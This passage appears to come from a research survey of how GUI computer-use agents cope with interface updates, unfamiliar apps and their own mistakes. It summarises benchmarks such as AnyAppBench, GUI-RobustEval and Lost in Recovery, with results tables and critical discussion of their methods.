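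The main experiment tested a small agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, that saves time by replaying paths from earlier runs. On the new releases, it solved 47.7% of tasks without recorded paths and 37.6% with paths from the old release. At steps that an update had broken, the agent still found something to click in 62.2% of cases and typically noticed the mismatch three steps later. A conventional script would often have stopped at the missing element, which is safer than clicking something else.

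The remedy was to check for the expected element before each recorded step and for the expected screen after it. When a check fails, the device sends a stronger model a description of the problem, usually including the part of the accessibility tree that changed, and gets back corrected steps. This raised the success rate to 93.8%, about the same as with paths recorded on the new release.

### Finding the right element on a changed page

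An agent can fail after a redesign because it can no longer find the right button or work out what to do. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested only the first kind of failure. They took 390 steps from saved web pages and used four versions of each page: the original, one with new styles and reordered buttons, one at 70% browser zoom and one with smaller text. The model is given one screenshot and one instruction and has to click inside the right element.

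Each instruction also came in two forms. A direct instruction names the target ("Click on 'Submit' button"), and a relational one gives its position relative to another element ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). Relational instructions become important when a redesign removes a label or puts two identical buttons on a page. The table gives the percentage of correct clicks.

| Model | Direct | Relational | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, 70% zoom |
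|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 45.0 | 83.6 | 40.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0 | 35.0 | 84.9 | 29.6 |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8 | 65.8 | 89.2 | 57.8 |

The models scored 27 to 56 points lower with relational instructions, and zooming out lowered scores by another 3 to 8 points. Wang and colleagues think the models have memorised where elements usually are at one scale, and they saw some clicks land where the target had been before the zoom. A simpler explanation for part of the drop from zooming out is that an element at 70% zoom covers about half its former area, so an equally imprecise click is more likely to miss.

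New styles barely affected average accuracy but changed which clicks succeeded. Across all models and settings, 378 correct clicks became wrong and 320 wrong ones became correct. Those 378 new failures matter to someone who needs the same task to keep working after an update.

Fine-tuning didn't close the gap. Wang and colleagues trained UI-TARS on up to 25,000 examples from altered pages, using LoRA, which adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters. Average performance fell, and it fell further with more data. On direct instructions at 70% zoom, accuracy dropped from 85.3% to 77.2% in one setting. Training on unaltered data also made the model worse, so the method is a likelier cause than the altered pages. Ishmam and Marino also found LoRA much less effective than training the whole model. GTA1, which was built from UI-TARS using reinforcement learning that rewards clicks on the target,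 scored far better on relational instructions, which suggests that this kind of training helps.

The effect of these losses on a whole task depends on whether the agent can recover from a missed click. GTA1's accuracy on direct instructions fell from 92.8% to 89.2% at 70% zoom. If a task needed ten such clicks and any miss ruined it, success would fall from 47% to 32%. If the agent noticed each miss and clicked again, success might barely fall. A test with one screenshot can't show which of these would happen, or whether a wrong click deleted something. It also supplies the right instruction at each step, whereas an agent using the 2024 news site has to work out for itself that it must click the icon before it can search.

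### The same app on different people's phones

Even without an update, two people can see different screens in the same app because their feeds and chat lists differ. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* tests agents on this variation with ten invented users and ten simulated apps, including versions of Reddit and Spotify. The layout and controls stay fixed, while each user's interests determine the content. Six open agents attempted 120 tasks per user. In half of the tasks, the target was the same for everyone, such as a particular post, and in the other half it came from the user's own content.

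Average success ranged from 43.8% for one user to 53.1% for another. For targets shared by everyone, the gap between the highest and lowest users' success rates was 6.9 points. That is weak evidence that the user matters, because with one run per task, chance could produce a gap of up to about 8 points. The gap for personal targets was 13.6 points, but those tasks differ between users and some may be harder.

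The agents succeeded for all ten users on only 17% to 26% of tasks. Chance also lowers this figure, because an agent that fails unpredictably will rarely succeed ten times in a row.

The agents' subgoal scores were about 12 points lower on screens with personal content than on screens that look the same for everyone. Personalisation may not be the whole cause, because picking one post out of a feed may be harder than pressing a menu button, regardless of whose feed it is. In typical failures, the agent opened a post with a similar title instead of scrolling on to the right one.

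The researchers then trained one agent by comparing runs for different users. Each comparison used four runs, two for each of two users, and rewarded a run for reaching subgoals that other runs had missed on personalised screens. For users the agent had not encountered before, success rose from 55.1% to 64.5%, and the share of tasks it completed for all ten of them rose from 20.0% to 27.5%. Training with eight users instead of one added almost 10 points, which is consistent with Ishmam and Marino's finding that variety in training helps with unfamiliar screens.

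### Designing interfaces for agents

Software makers could also keep their interfaces easy for agents to use. Liu and colleagues based their paired interfaces on four design rules. The rule about consistent layouts and controls by itself raised Qwen3-VL's success rate from 26% to 38% and that of the Agent-S3 framework from 18% to 45%. All four rules together raised Agent-S3's success rate from 21% to 61%. Human judges who compared screenshots of the old and new designs mostly rated them equal, but they didn't have to use the interfaces.

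The experiment didn't test stability over time. In one example of the consistency rule, the new design replaces dragging an image with buttons for moving and rotating it. That makes the interface easier to use, but the experiment doesn't show what happens if a vendor later changes those buttons.

In *Affora*, Gao (2026) gave five kinds of control sixteen visual themes without changing their machine-readable structure, meaning the controls' names, states and choices. Agents on GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, OpenAI's small and mid-sized models, completed 99.5% of tasks when they read the page structure, the same rate as with the browser's standard controls. When they worked from pixels, they completed 92%, compared with 94% for the standard controls. The tasks were short and success rates were already high, so longer tasks might reveal larger losses.

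Changing the structure had a much larger effect. Gao built sixty kinds of control in plain HTML and in eight popular component libraries, which are collections of ready-made buttons, menus and dialogs. The mid-sized model completed 91% of tasks with plain HTML and between 68.3% and 86.7% with the libraries. A company that switches libraries could therefore make its site harder for agents to use without changing what people can do on it.

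Gao's design rules helped only where an interface had the problem they address. In one administration tool, success rose from 23% to 64% on targets hidden behind labels that didn't suggest their contents, but it didn't improve on targets that were already visible. Success barely changed in two other applications. On Gao's main test set, a text file that explains the interface to agents did as well as a redesign, with much less effort. Both raised success from 46 of 60 runs to all 60. The file is useful only while it is accurate, so the vendor would have to update it with every redesign.

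## Experiments with unfamiliar applications

Applications that do the same job may differ in the steps they require as well as in where they place their controls. One contacts app may have a star on each entry for marking favourites, while another puts that option in a menu that appears only after the entry is saved. Testing whether an agent can cope with such differences requires an application it hasn't seen, and "unseen" can mean several things.

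### What "unseen" can mean

The table lists four kinds of novelty, from mild to severe, that an agent trained to add events in one calendar app could face. The same distinctions apply to websites.

| What is new | Example | What the agent can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or details of the task | A different date and title | The whole route through the app |
| Type of task | Deleting an event | The app's screens and controls |
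| Application in a known category | Another calendar app | The general procedure for adding events |
| Category | A banking app | General habits, such as looking for a menu |

In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) built an early test of how well agents handle unfamiliar websites. They collected 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites and trained models on 1,009 of the tasks. The three test sets contained new tasks on websites from the training data, tasks on new websites in familiar fields such as travel and shopping, and tasks in two fields, information and services, that the training data left out. The best model chose the right element and action in 52.0% of steps on familiar websites, 38.9% on new websites in familiar fields and 39.6% in new fields.

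Scores were therefore about 13 points lower on new websites, and they did not fall further when the field was also new. Deng and colleagues concluded that the difficulty lies in how sites are designed rather than in their subject. They scored each step separately on stored pages, and the model completed about 3 to 5% of whole tasks in each set.

There is only weak evidence that the new websites were harder in themselves. GPT-3.5, which saw only three examples, scored between 16% and 19% on all three sets. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes an agent trained on other data that also did about equally well on all three. GPT-4's score fell from 36.2% on familiar websites to 26.4% in new fields, but it was tested on just 50 tasks per set.

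Even tests of the mildest kind of novelty, new tasks on familiar websites, can include tasks that closely resemble the training tasks. *AdaptAgent* (2024) compared the wording of Mind2Web's training tasks with that of its "new" tasks on familiar websites, found many close matches, and had to divide the tasks again to keep similar ones out of the test set.

*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) introduced AndroidControl, a dataset of 15,283 human demonstrations in 833 Android apps. Its four test sets contain tasks like those in training, new tasks, new apps and new app categories, though the last three overlap. More training data steadily improved results on the first set. For high-level instructions outside the training domain, Li and colleagues estimated that robust performance would take ten to a hundred times as much data.

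These test sets are unseen only relative to one training dataset. A model that was never trained on tasks in an app may still have been trained on its manual, its source code and years of users' questions about it, because developers train large models on much of the web. Developers rarely publish a full list of their training data, so researchers can usually say only that an app was absent from a particular stage of training.

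### The same tasks in 52 apps

Ordinary benchmarks tie each task to one app, so a high score doesn't show whether the agent can do the same task in other apps. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports the maximum score on AndroidWorld for a system that splits tasks into parts. To find out how much of this success carries over, Tran, Koh and colleagues built AnyAppBench, which keeps the task fixed and changes the app (*Same Tasks, Different Apps*, 2026).

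AnyAppBench covers ten categories of app, including calendars, contacts, maps and finance, with ten task templates in each. A template is a task with blanks for details such as names and dates. Of the 100 templates, 48 keep the purpose of an AndroidWorld task and 52 are new. The benchmark combines them with 11 apps from AndroidWorld and 41 new ones, for a total of 520 task-app pairs.

Each task has the same instruction, starting data, step limit and success condition in every app. For "set an alarm for 6:00 PM", the agent must finish with an active alarm at that time, but it can use any sequence of actions to set it. Each pair of task and app has its own checking program. The agents received screenshots and a shortened accessibility tree, and attempted each pair three times.

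Eleven agents worked from the instruction alone. Their average success rate fell from 38.7% on the original apps to 27.3% on the new ones, a robustness ratio of 0.71. Two other agents planned with GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3.1 Pro and used a separate model to find the coordinates. The next table gives success rates in percent for some of the agents and the average of all 13.

| Agent | AndroidWorld tasks, original apps | AndroidWorld tasks, new apps | Added tasks, original apps | Added tasks, new apps |
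|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1 | 52.1 | 79.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4 | 41.8 | 66.6 | 47.8 |
| UI-Voyager | 53.9 | 28.6 | 23.2 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.4 | 25.3 | 40.0 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7 | 17.7 | 21.4 | 15.7 |
| Average of 13 | 46.0 | 32.7 | 45.2 | 31.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 29.0 percentage points on the AndroidWorld tasks, more than any other agent. Tran and colleagues note that the agents that do best on the original apps lose the most. This is partly because an agent that starts at 20.7% can't lose 29 points. Gemini's robustness ratio on these tasks was 0.64, not far below the average. The loss is still striking because an agent using the same model achieved 97.5% on updated versions of AndroidWorld apps, although the two experiments used different tasks and set-ups.

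The published results for single apps give slightly different averages from these, and the paper's tables are inconsistent about which clock app is the original. Recalculating the averages for all 13 agents gives a drop of about 10 points with one clock app as the original and 15 with the other, so the main finding holds either way.

Success rates also varied widely between apps. On the AndroidWorld tasks for contacts, the 13 agents averaged 85% in Google Contacts and 9% in an app called Connect You. One of them, UI-Venus-Navi-72B, succeeded in every run in Google Contacts and Simple Contacts Pro SE but failed every run in Connect You. Each of those results comes from only six runs, but for most agents the standard deviation across new apps was between 20 and 37 points.

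Agents seem to do better in a replacement app when its interface resembles the original's. Fossify Calendar is based on the code of Simple Calendar Pro, AndroidWorld's original calendar app. On the AndroidWorld tasks, agents' average success rate was 44% in Fossify Calendar and 36% in the original, but 15 to 23% in the other three calendars. A company therefore has to test an agent in the calendar app the company uses.

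Some failures may be technical. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 each failed all 30 runs in Chrono, a clock app, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded in 18. Both large models did well in Chrono when the separate model chose the coordinates. If Gemini had succeeded in all 30 Chrono runs, its average over the 41 new apps would have risen by only 2.4 points.

### Are the new apps simply harder?

The drop could instead be due to the original apps being easier to use, in which case even an agent that had never seen any of the apps would do worse on the new ones. Li and colleagues point out that popular apps tend to have friendlier interfaces and better-labelled accessibility trees. Google Contacts is one of the original apps, while many of the new ones are small projects.

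Tran and colleagues kept a pair only if a person could complete the task using the same six basic actions as the agent, such as tapping and typing. This excludes tasks that are impossible in the new app, but not those that take twice as many taps or depend on a badly labelled icon. The researchers don't report how often people succeeded or how long they took in each app. The shared step limit also puts agents at a disadvantage when a task takes more steps.

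UI-Voyager provides the best evidence that familiarity matters. Its developers trained it on more than 7,000 tasks generated from AndroidWorld (*UI-Voyager*, 2026). When the app changed, it lost 25.3 points on AndroidWorld tasks but only 4.1 on the added tasks. The average agent lost about the same on both, so the new apps can't be much harder for one group than for the other. UI-Voyager had apparently learned particular tasks in particular apps.

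For the other agents, the equal losses are harder to interpret. Tran and colleagues take them as a sign that the gap comes from the app and not from the way they wrote the tasks. That is reasonable, but an agent could lose 13 points on both groups either because it doesn't know the new apps or because they are harder. The original apps aren't always easier, though. Across all map tasks, agents did slightly better in the two new apps than in OsmAnd, the original.

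The drop from 38.7% to 27.3% is therefore a good estimate of the effect of replacing these original apps with these new ones, but not of the effect of unfamiliarity alone. Separating unfamiliarity from other differences between the apps would take another experiment. Researchers could count the steps and errors of people who knew none of the apps as they did the tasks, or a developer could train an agent only on the new apps and see whether the gap reversed.

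### Knowing what to do and finding the controls

An agent in an unfamiliar app might be unable to work out which steps the task requires, or it might work out the steps but not find the controls. To test this, Tran and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a short list of sub-goals for each task. They gave it only the instruction, so the list could include "save the contact" but not where the Save button was. Five small agents then attempted the tasks with and without the list, in 5,165 matched pairs of runs.

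In messaging, file management, maps, contacts and clocks, the list of sub-goals raised success from 37.8% to 40.9% (3.2 points before rounding). In to-do lists, notes, finance, music and calendars, it lowered success from 18.3% to 14.8% (3.5 points). Over all the pairs, it lowered success by about half a point. In the categories where sub-goals helped, they helped more in the original apps (6.2 points) than in the new ones (2.3 points), although that difference could be due to chance.

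Tran and colleagues conclude that sub-goals specify what an agent should do but not where to find each control in a new interface. The results fit this, but they don't show that planning is unimportant. A general list can't include steps specific to one app, such as creating an account before adding an expense. Working out those steps is also planning, and the agent can do it only by exploring the app. The supplied lists may also have been wrong for some apps, and a stronger agent might have made better use of them.

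People who reviewed 559 failed runs attributed 194 to grounding errors, 151 to planning errors and 51 to both. Most of the rest involved faulty commands or problems with the app or test environment. Planning errors made up 45% of the sampled failures in the five categories where sub-goals helped, compared with 15% in the other five. This fits the idea that the lists of sub-goals mainly corrected poor plans, but different people may have labelled the two groups of categories, and each run received only one label.

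Automatic labels were much less useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled most failures as planning errors, while Qwen3-VL-30B labeled most as grounding errors or faulty commands. With six labels available, the two models' labels matched for only 26% of the runs, barely more often than expected by chance.

Using a separate model to find coordinates did not close the gap either. With one, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 12.8 points on AndroidWorld tasks in new apps and 27.3 points on the added tasks. Some failures involve the sequence of actions that an app requires. GPT-5.1, for example, created a contact and marked it as a favourite in Google Contacts, but in Right Contact it entered the name and number and never saved them. The checking program recorded a failure, but this result does not show whether the agent told the user that the contact was missing.

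### Training on some apps and testing on others

*Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AndroidWorld-Generalization, a benchmark that measures how much training in some situations improves an agent in others. Each gain is the difference between results on the same test tasks before and after training, so differences in difficulty between old and new apps distort it less than in AnyAppBench.

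They started with UI-TARS-7B and used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The agent attempts each training task eight times, and a program gives each attempt a reward R of 1 or 0. With μ as the mean reward of the group and σ as its standard deviation, every action in an attempt becomes more or less likely according to

A = (R − μ) / σ.

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a value of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, the agent learns nothing from the task because there is no success to compare them with. This is a particular problem in an unfamiliar app, where early attempts may all fail.

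| What was new in the test | Training tasks | Test tasks | Gain in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of the task | 1,149 | 234 | 21.8 points |
| Type of task | 836 | 54 | 15.7 points |
| App | 905, in 12 apps | 48, in 5 apps | 8.3 points |

Success on the training tasks kept rising after success on new task types and new apps levelled off. Gu and colleagues also report a gain of 26.1 points for training that began with easy tasks, but they measured it on all 116 AndroidWorld templates, so it isn't comparable with the results in the last two rows.

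The 8.3-point gain is four more tasks out of 48, which could be due to chance. Another training algorithm, PPO, gave the same gain on the same tasks, so some real improvement seems likely, though its size is uncertain. Again, "new" means only that the five test apps were absent from this training stage. UI-TARS had already learned from a large collection of recorded runs, which may have included them.

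### Learning an app on arrival

An agent can get better at an unfamiliar app by practising in it. Gu and colleagues gave their trained agent eight practice tasks in each of the five new apps and 50 further training steps. With a separate copy of the model for each app, success rose by 10.4 points, which was 6.3 points better than with one copy for all five. The practice tasks used the same templates as the test tasks, with different details, so neither the app nor the type of task was new to the agent by the time of the test.

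Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CoAdapt-GUI*, added written notes to this kind of practice. The notes describe when a procedure applies, its steps, known ways to fail and how to check that the task is finished. Notes from other apps can carry over to a new one, but only after a filter has rejected any that contain app names, button labels or coordinates. In the larger of their two experiments, practice in a new app worked like this:

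1. The agent attempts a practice task four times with each of up to two versions of the notes.
2. A program checks the results, and the versions that led to more successes get higher ratings.
3. A language model compares successful and failed attempts and proposes a revision for later rounds.
4. From time to time, training adjusts a small set of added parameters, comparing only attempts at the same task with the same notes.

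After 20 rounds, the notes and parameters stay fixed for the test. The table gives success rates in percent. The first column is from the benchmark by Gu and colleagues. The others are from a larger set of apps, with a different base model and test tasks of types that the agent hadn't practised.

| What practice changed | New apps, practised task types | New apps, new task types | Of these, known categories | Of these, new categories |
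|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.1 | 38.6 | 47.2 | 29.4 |
| Parameters only | 37.5 | 40.0 | 53.7 | 25.5 |
| Notes only | 35.0 | 48.1 | 63.9 | 31.4 |
| Both | 45.0 | 52.9 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Adjusting only the parameters helped with practised types of task but hardly at all with new ones. The agent may have learned those tasks more than the app, though the different base models make the comparison uncertain. Notes carried over better. In known categories, notes from other apps raised success from 47.2% to 56.5% before the agent had practised. In new categories, which had no such notes, the full method gained only 4.9 points, or two to three more successes in about 50 test runs.

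For each app, the method needs up to 160 attempts and about 9 to 10 hours on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip. That would be practical for a company that will use one new app for years, but not for an agent that visits a website once. In Chrome, every attempt in the first 11 rounds failed, and a revised version of the notes led to a success in the twelfth.

A more serious obstacle is that practice requires a way to reset the device and a program that checks whether each attempt succeeded, and an ordinary phone has neither. Guo and colleagues practised in resettable simulated phones because an agent exploring a new app could reveal private information or do something irreversible. An agent learning to send messages by trial and error, for example, shouldn't practise on the user's real contacts.

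Another approach is to show the agent a video exploration of an app before giving it a task. For *GUI-Xplore*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recorded 115 hours of video in which an automatic tool explored 207 apps and people explored another 105. Their agent picks out the frames where an action changes the screen, describes each screen in text and groups similar screens. From these groups it builds a map of the app that shows which actions lead from one screen to another. A language model then uses the map to work out how to do a task that the video doesn't show.

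On 500 steps in 20 unfamiliar apps, this agent chose correctly 30.4% of the time, compared with 15.8% for CogAgent, the best of the existing models tested. The two systems also differed in model and training, so the tour may not account for the whole difference. The test was offline and required answers in text, so the agent never had to carry out its plan.

This kind of exploration needs no rewards and no new training for each app, but the text description of a 20-minute video came to about 5.1 million tokens (short pieces of text) per app. Grouping similar screens reduced this to about 45,000. Someone also has to record the video, which can expose private data if it shows a real person's account.

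## Experiments that start the agent from a mistake

Many runs fail because of the agent's own mistakes, such as typing a formula into the wrong cell, rather than external problems like pop-ups and slow pages. To measure how well agents recover from these policy-induced errors, researchers start an agent in a state where the mistake has already happened and let it continue.

### The stages of recovery

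Suppose an agent has to calculate people's ages in column D of a spreadsheet but has typed the formula into C2. To recover, it must notice that something is wrong, perhaps because column D is still empty. It then has to find the cause, which may be several steps back, choose a remedy and carry it out.

| Remedy | In the spreadsheet | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Type the formula again | The cursor may still be in the wrong cell |
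| Go back | Return to D2 and continue | The wrong formula stays in C2 |
| Undo | Press Ctrl+Z | The program may have no undo, or may undo too much |
| Restart | Reopen the original file | All progress is lost |
| Ask | Ask the user what to do | Nobody may be there to answer |

### A form that may already have been submitted

The choice is harder when the agent can't tell what its last action did. Suppose it fills in an expense claim on a company website, and the page freezes after it clicks Submit. The screen looks the same whether the claim arrived and the server's reply got lost or the claim never arrived.

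Clicking again is right if the claim never arrived, but files it twice if it did. Reloading the page may just bring up an empty form, and restarting the task leads to another submission. The agent should first open the list of submitted claims or look for a confirmation email. If the site offers neither, it should ask the user.

Checking isn't always worth the trouble. Let p be the probability that the first claim arrived, D the loss from a duplicate and M the loss from a missing claim. Clicking again without checking loses pD on average, and leaving things as they are loses (1 − p)M. A reliable check is worth making if the loss from making it is smaller than either amount. The agent should check before repeating a bank transfer, where D is large, but it can click again on a frozen search page, where D is almost zero.

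Going back to a saved checkpoint doesn't solve the problem either. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that restoring the agent does not in general restore the outside world. If the checkpoint was saved just before the click, the company's server may already have the claim, but the restored agent has no memory of clicking and will submit the claim again.

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, sort actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. Submitting a claim, for example, is compensatable if the site lets the user withdraw it afterwards. In their prototype, a separate verifier checks the screen again before a task counts as finished, instead of relying on the agent's own report. In a study with 37 people, the prototype increased users' trust and their sense of control over recovery. The study doesn't show whether agents recover more often, because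 the researchers kept the outcomes the same in both conditions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that rollback is the rarest capability it covers, and that undoing outside effects such as payments is rarer still.

### GUI-RobustEval

Most experiments on recovery avoid this difficulty by using computers that the tester can reset completely. For GUI-RobustEval, Bu and colleagues collected about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld. Experts located the action that caused each failure, labelled the type of error and corrected any earlier, unrelated mistakes. This produced 1,216 test cases at error depths 0, 1, 3 and 5, which would come from 304 failures if each appears at all four depths.

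For each case, a program restores the starting state and replays the recorded steps. The agent under test then receives a history of those steps, converted to its own format, and has to finish the task. The replayed steps count towards its limit of 50. Bu and colleagues ran each case three times and also measured awareness, which is whether the agent recognises the mistake in its first thought after taking over. Qwen3-VL-Plus labelled awareness, and its labels matched human labels on at least 96% of a sample.

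The table gives awareness and the success rate at each depth, in percent. Jedi-7B is a separate model that finds the right place on the screen, and the two RoTS models are from Bu and colleagues.

| Agent | Awareness | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4 | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| RoTS-32B | 58.8 | 49.7 | 41.8 | 36.5 | 33.2 |
| RoTS-7B | 51.9 | 43.5 | 36.6 | 30.1 | 26.7 |
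| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3 | 45.5 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 25.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.0 | 39.6 | 34.2 | 27.8 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9 | 23.4 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.9 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 |

### What depth 0 means

Bu and colleagues describe depth 0 in two incompatible ways. They say they built each case by replaying the correct steps, the original mistake and then d further steps, so a case at depth 0 contains one mistake. But when they describe the experiments, they define depth 0 as the "verified-correct prefix only", which contains no mistake.

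The second description is probably right. Bu and colleagues' conference slides include an example at depth 5 with five wrong steps, numbered 4 to 8, whereas the first description would give six. The scores also support the second description. Qwen3-VL-Plus succeeded in 55.1% of cases at depth 0 but solves only 35.2% of OSWorld tasks from the beginning, and UI-TARS and OpenCUA-32B show similar gaps. The benchmark's tasks come from failed runs, so they are unlikely to be easier than average. A head start of correct steps would explain the higher scores, but this evidence isn't conclusive, because cases with a mistake also begin with correct steps.

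If depth 0 contains no mistake, the drop in success from depth 0 to depth 1 measures the harm done by the first wrong step, and the drop from depth 1 to depth 5 measures the harm done by the next four. Qwen3-VL-Plus lost 9.0 points in the first drop and 12.6 in the second, while GPT-5.1 lost 6.9 and 5.3. The published averages for success after an error would also be too high in that case, because they include depth 0. Excluding it lowers the average for Qwen3-VL-Plus from 42.9% to 38.8%.

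The fall in score from depth 1 to depth 5 doesn't depend on this question. Qwen3-VL-Plus lost 27% of its depth-1 score, and GPT-5.1 lost 32%. Bu and colleagues suggest that scores fall because the computer drifts further from the goal and because the longer history of wrong steps misleads the agent. Their design changes both at once. A tester could separate the two effects by putting an agent in the same bad state without the history.

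### Noticing an error and recovering from it

GPT-5.1 noticed errors about equally often with and without Jedi-7B, but at depth 5 it succeeded in 29.1% of cases with Jedi-7B and 11.2% without it. Bu and colleagues conclude that separating planning from grounding helps the agent recover from errors, even though it doesn't notice them more often.

However, the gap between GPT-5.1 alone and GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B already existed at depth 0. At depth 5, GPT-5.1 kept 48% of its depth-0 score when it worked alone and 52% with Jedi-7B. If depth 0 contains no mistake, Jedi-7B makes GPT-5.1 much better at operating a computer in general but hardly better at recovering from mistakes. Recovery requires accurate clicks, so an agent that often misses its target will also fail to fix mistakes.

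Bu and colleagues also call awareness a prerequisite for recovery, but awareness as they measure it can't be one, because GUI-Owl-7B recognised the mistake in only 5.9% of cases and still completed 10.4% at depth 5. Some agents probably notice the mistake a few steps later or fix it without mentioning it, and some mistakes, such as a click that did nothing, need no repair.

Success also varies with the kind of mistake. The next table gives the average success rate of five leading agents for each kind. The counts add up to more than 304 because one mistake can have several labels.

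| Type of error | Labelled failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | 21 | 45.4% |
| Wrong button or menu item | 64 | 43.1% |
| Action without effect | 68 | 42.6% |
| Inaccurate click or drag | 105 | 35.2% |
| Necessary step left out | 67 | 28.6% |
| Wrong shortcut, command or function | 50 | 23.1% |
| Lack of knowledge about the program | 31 | 22.9% |
| Wrong value or option | 36 | 22.8% |
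| Misunderstood task | 23 | 16.7% |
| Wrong file, cell range or slide | 40 | 12.7% |
| Failure to stop when finished | 13 | 11.1% |

Agents recover best from mistakes that show on the screen straight away. An agent that has misunderstood the task may see exactly the screen it expects. These averages include depth 0, though, so some types of mistake may score low partly because they occur in harder tasks.

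One of the failures to stop happened in a task where the agent had to keep a website from opening when Chrome started. The replayed agent had nearly finished the task by choosing a correct setting, but then strayed into the search engine settings. OpenCUA took over there and did new damage by deleting Bing from the list of search engines. Bu and colleagues' own model instead went back to the startup page and removed the unwanted site.

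### Seeing what an action changed

To notice a mistake, an agent usually has to compare the screen before and after an action. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) tested this skill in *Desktop-Delta Bench* with recordings of people doing office work on Linux. They point out that a saved file and an unsaved one may look the same on screen except for a single character in the title bar.

In 463 of the 2,013 test items, a model sees three shuffled screenshots and has to put them in order. In 105 of these items, one screenshot is a decoy from another recording, and the model has to pick it out without knowing whether there is one. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, gave exactly the right answer on 65.1% of the items without a decoy and 65.7% of those with one. Guessing would give 8.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 identified up to 97.1% of the decoys but often put the two remaining screenshots in the wrong order.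 More reasoning made little difference. In 38 to 46% of their failures, GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3 repeated the order in which they saw the screenshots.

The other 1,550 items show the screen just before and just after one action, and the model has to name the action. Models recognised clicks almost perfectly, but the best one identified the exact key combination in only 46.4% of the items with a keyboard command.

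These scores probably underestimate what agents can do during a task. An agent knows the order of its own screenshots and which keys it has just pressed, so it has the easier job of judging whether its action worked as intended. Pillai and colleagues' results are better evidence that models overlook or misread changes than of how often these errors make a task fail.

In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined failed runs of their agent, which uses a reflector module to compare the screens before and after each action and judge whether the action worked. Of 223 failed runs on OSWorld-Verified with GUI-Owl-32B, 61 failed because the reflector judged wrongly. In 43 of these, it misidentified what had changed, and in the other 18 it identified the changes correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

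They then split the reflector's job into two steps. First, a program marks the regions of the screen that changed, and the model describes them given only where the agent clicked, not the purpose of the action. The model then receives the purpose and judges whether the action succeeded. This order keeps the intended result from biasing the description. Success rose by an average of 5.9 points across four models, while each task took about 16% longer.

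The gain for GUI-Owl-32B was 7.1 points. If correcting every wrong judgement had made all 61 runs succeed, the gain would have been about 17 points on the 361 tasks. Better comparison of screens therefore helps, but most of the failed runs had other causes.

### Going back, undoing and restarting

After noticing a mistake, an agent can try to return to a state from before it happened. It is hard to tell whether it has succeeded, because two identical screens can hide different files or settings. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, solve this with a behavioural test. The agent has truly returned to an earlier state if the same later actions now lead to the same result. Their procedure works like this:

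1. They collect an agent's successful runs, replay each one several times and keep those that succeed every time.
2. They replay a run up to a chosen step and then let a disruptive policy act until the computer is in a wrong state.
3. The agent gets a limited number of steps to return to the chosen point.
4. A program carries out the rest of the original run. Recovery counts as successful if this completes the task and the restored screen also matched the original.

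Agents rarely returned to the earlier state when left to continue as usual. When they were explicitly told to return, their success rate rose more than tenfold. Bang and colleagues conclude that agents have the ability to recover but don't use it.

That conclusion holds only for the last stage of recovery. The explicit instructions included a screenshot of the target state and information about its hidden part, so the agent no longer had to notice the error, find its cause or choose a remedy. The low rate without instructions may also understate how well the agent handles mistakes, because an agent that leaves the mistake in place and finds another route to the goal may serve the user just as well, even though it hasn't restored the earlier state.

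In a separate experiment, Bang and colleagues took OSWorld tasks that an agent called EvoCUA-32B had failed, restored an earlier state and let the agent try again up to five times. Resuming from a point partway through the run worked better than restarting from the beginning, especially when the agent had only one or two attempts. This held even when they picked the point at random, probably because a restart discards correct work that the agent must then repeat without making a new mistake. However, the testers restored the earlier state for the agent, and did so perfectly. When agents did the restoring themselves, Bang and colleagues found that poor recovery could make matters worse.

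Two other papers report how often agents recover on their own. *BEAP-Agent* (2026) describes a desktop agent that stores snapshots of its progress and goes back when it gets stuck. The agent went back in 35.8% of tasks, reached a valid state in 65.5% of those attempts and took 2.72 steps per attempt on average. *PrecogUI* (2026) separates three operations that people often group together as rollback: retrying with another action, navigating back through the interface, and restoring a checkpoint, which works only in simulated devices that support it. On one phone dataset, its agent used recovery in 15.3% of runs and succeeded in 73.1% of those.

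Both systems start a recovery only after detecting a problem, so their recovery rates exclude mistakes that went unnoticed. An agent can also return to a valid state without finishing the task. Still, the figures suggest that ordinary navigation can repair many mistakes with little overhead and without special access to the computer.

### Repairs with a person's help

If agents can carry out a repair but struggle to see when and where they need one, a little human guidance should help them a lot. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system that shows the user its plan and lets them correct it during the run. The user can edit steps, write a short instruction or draw on a screenshot to mark the right button. The system then revises only the steps it has not yet completed.

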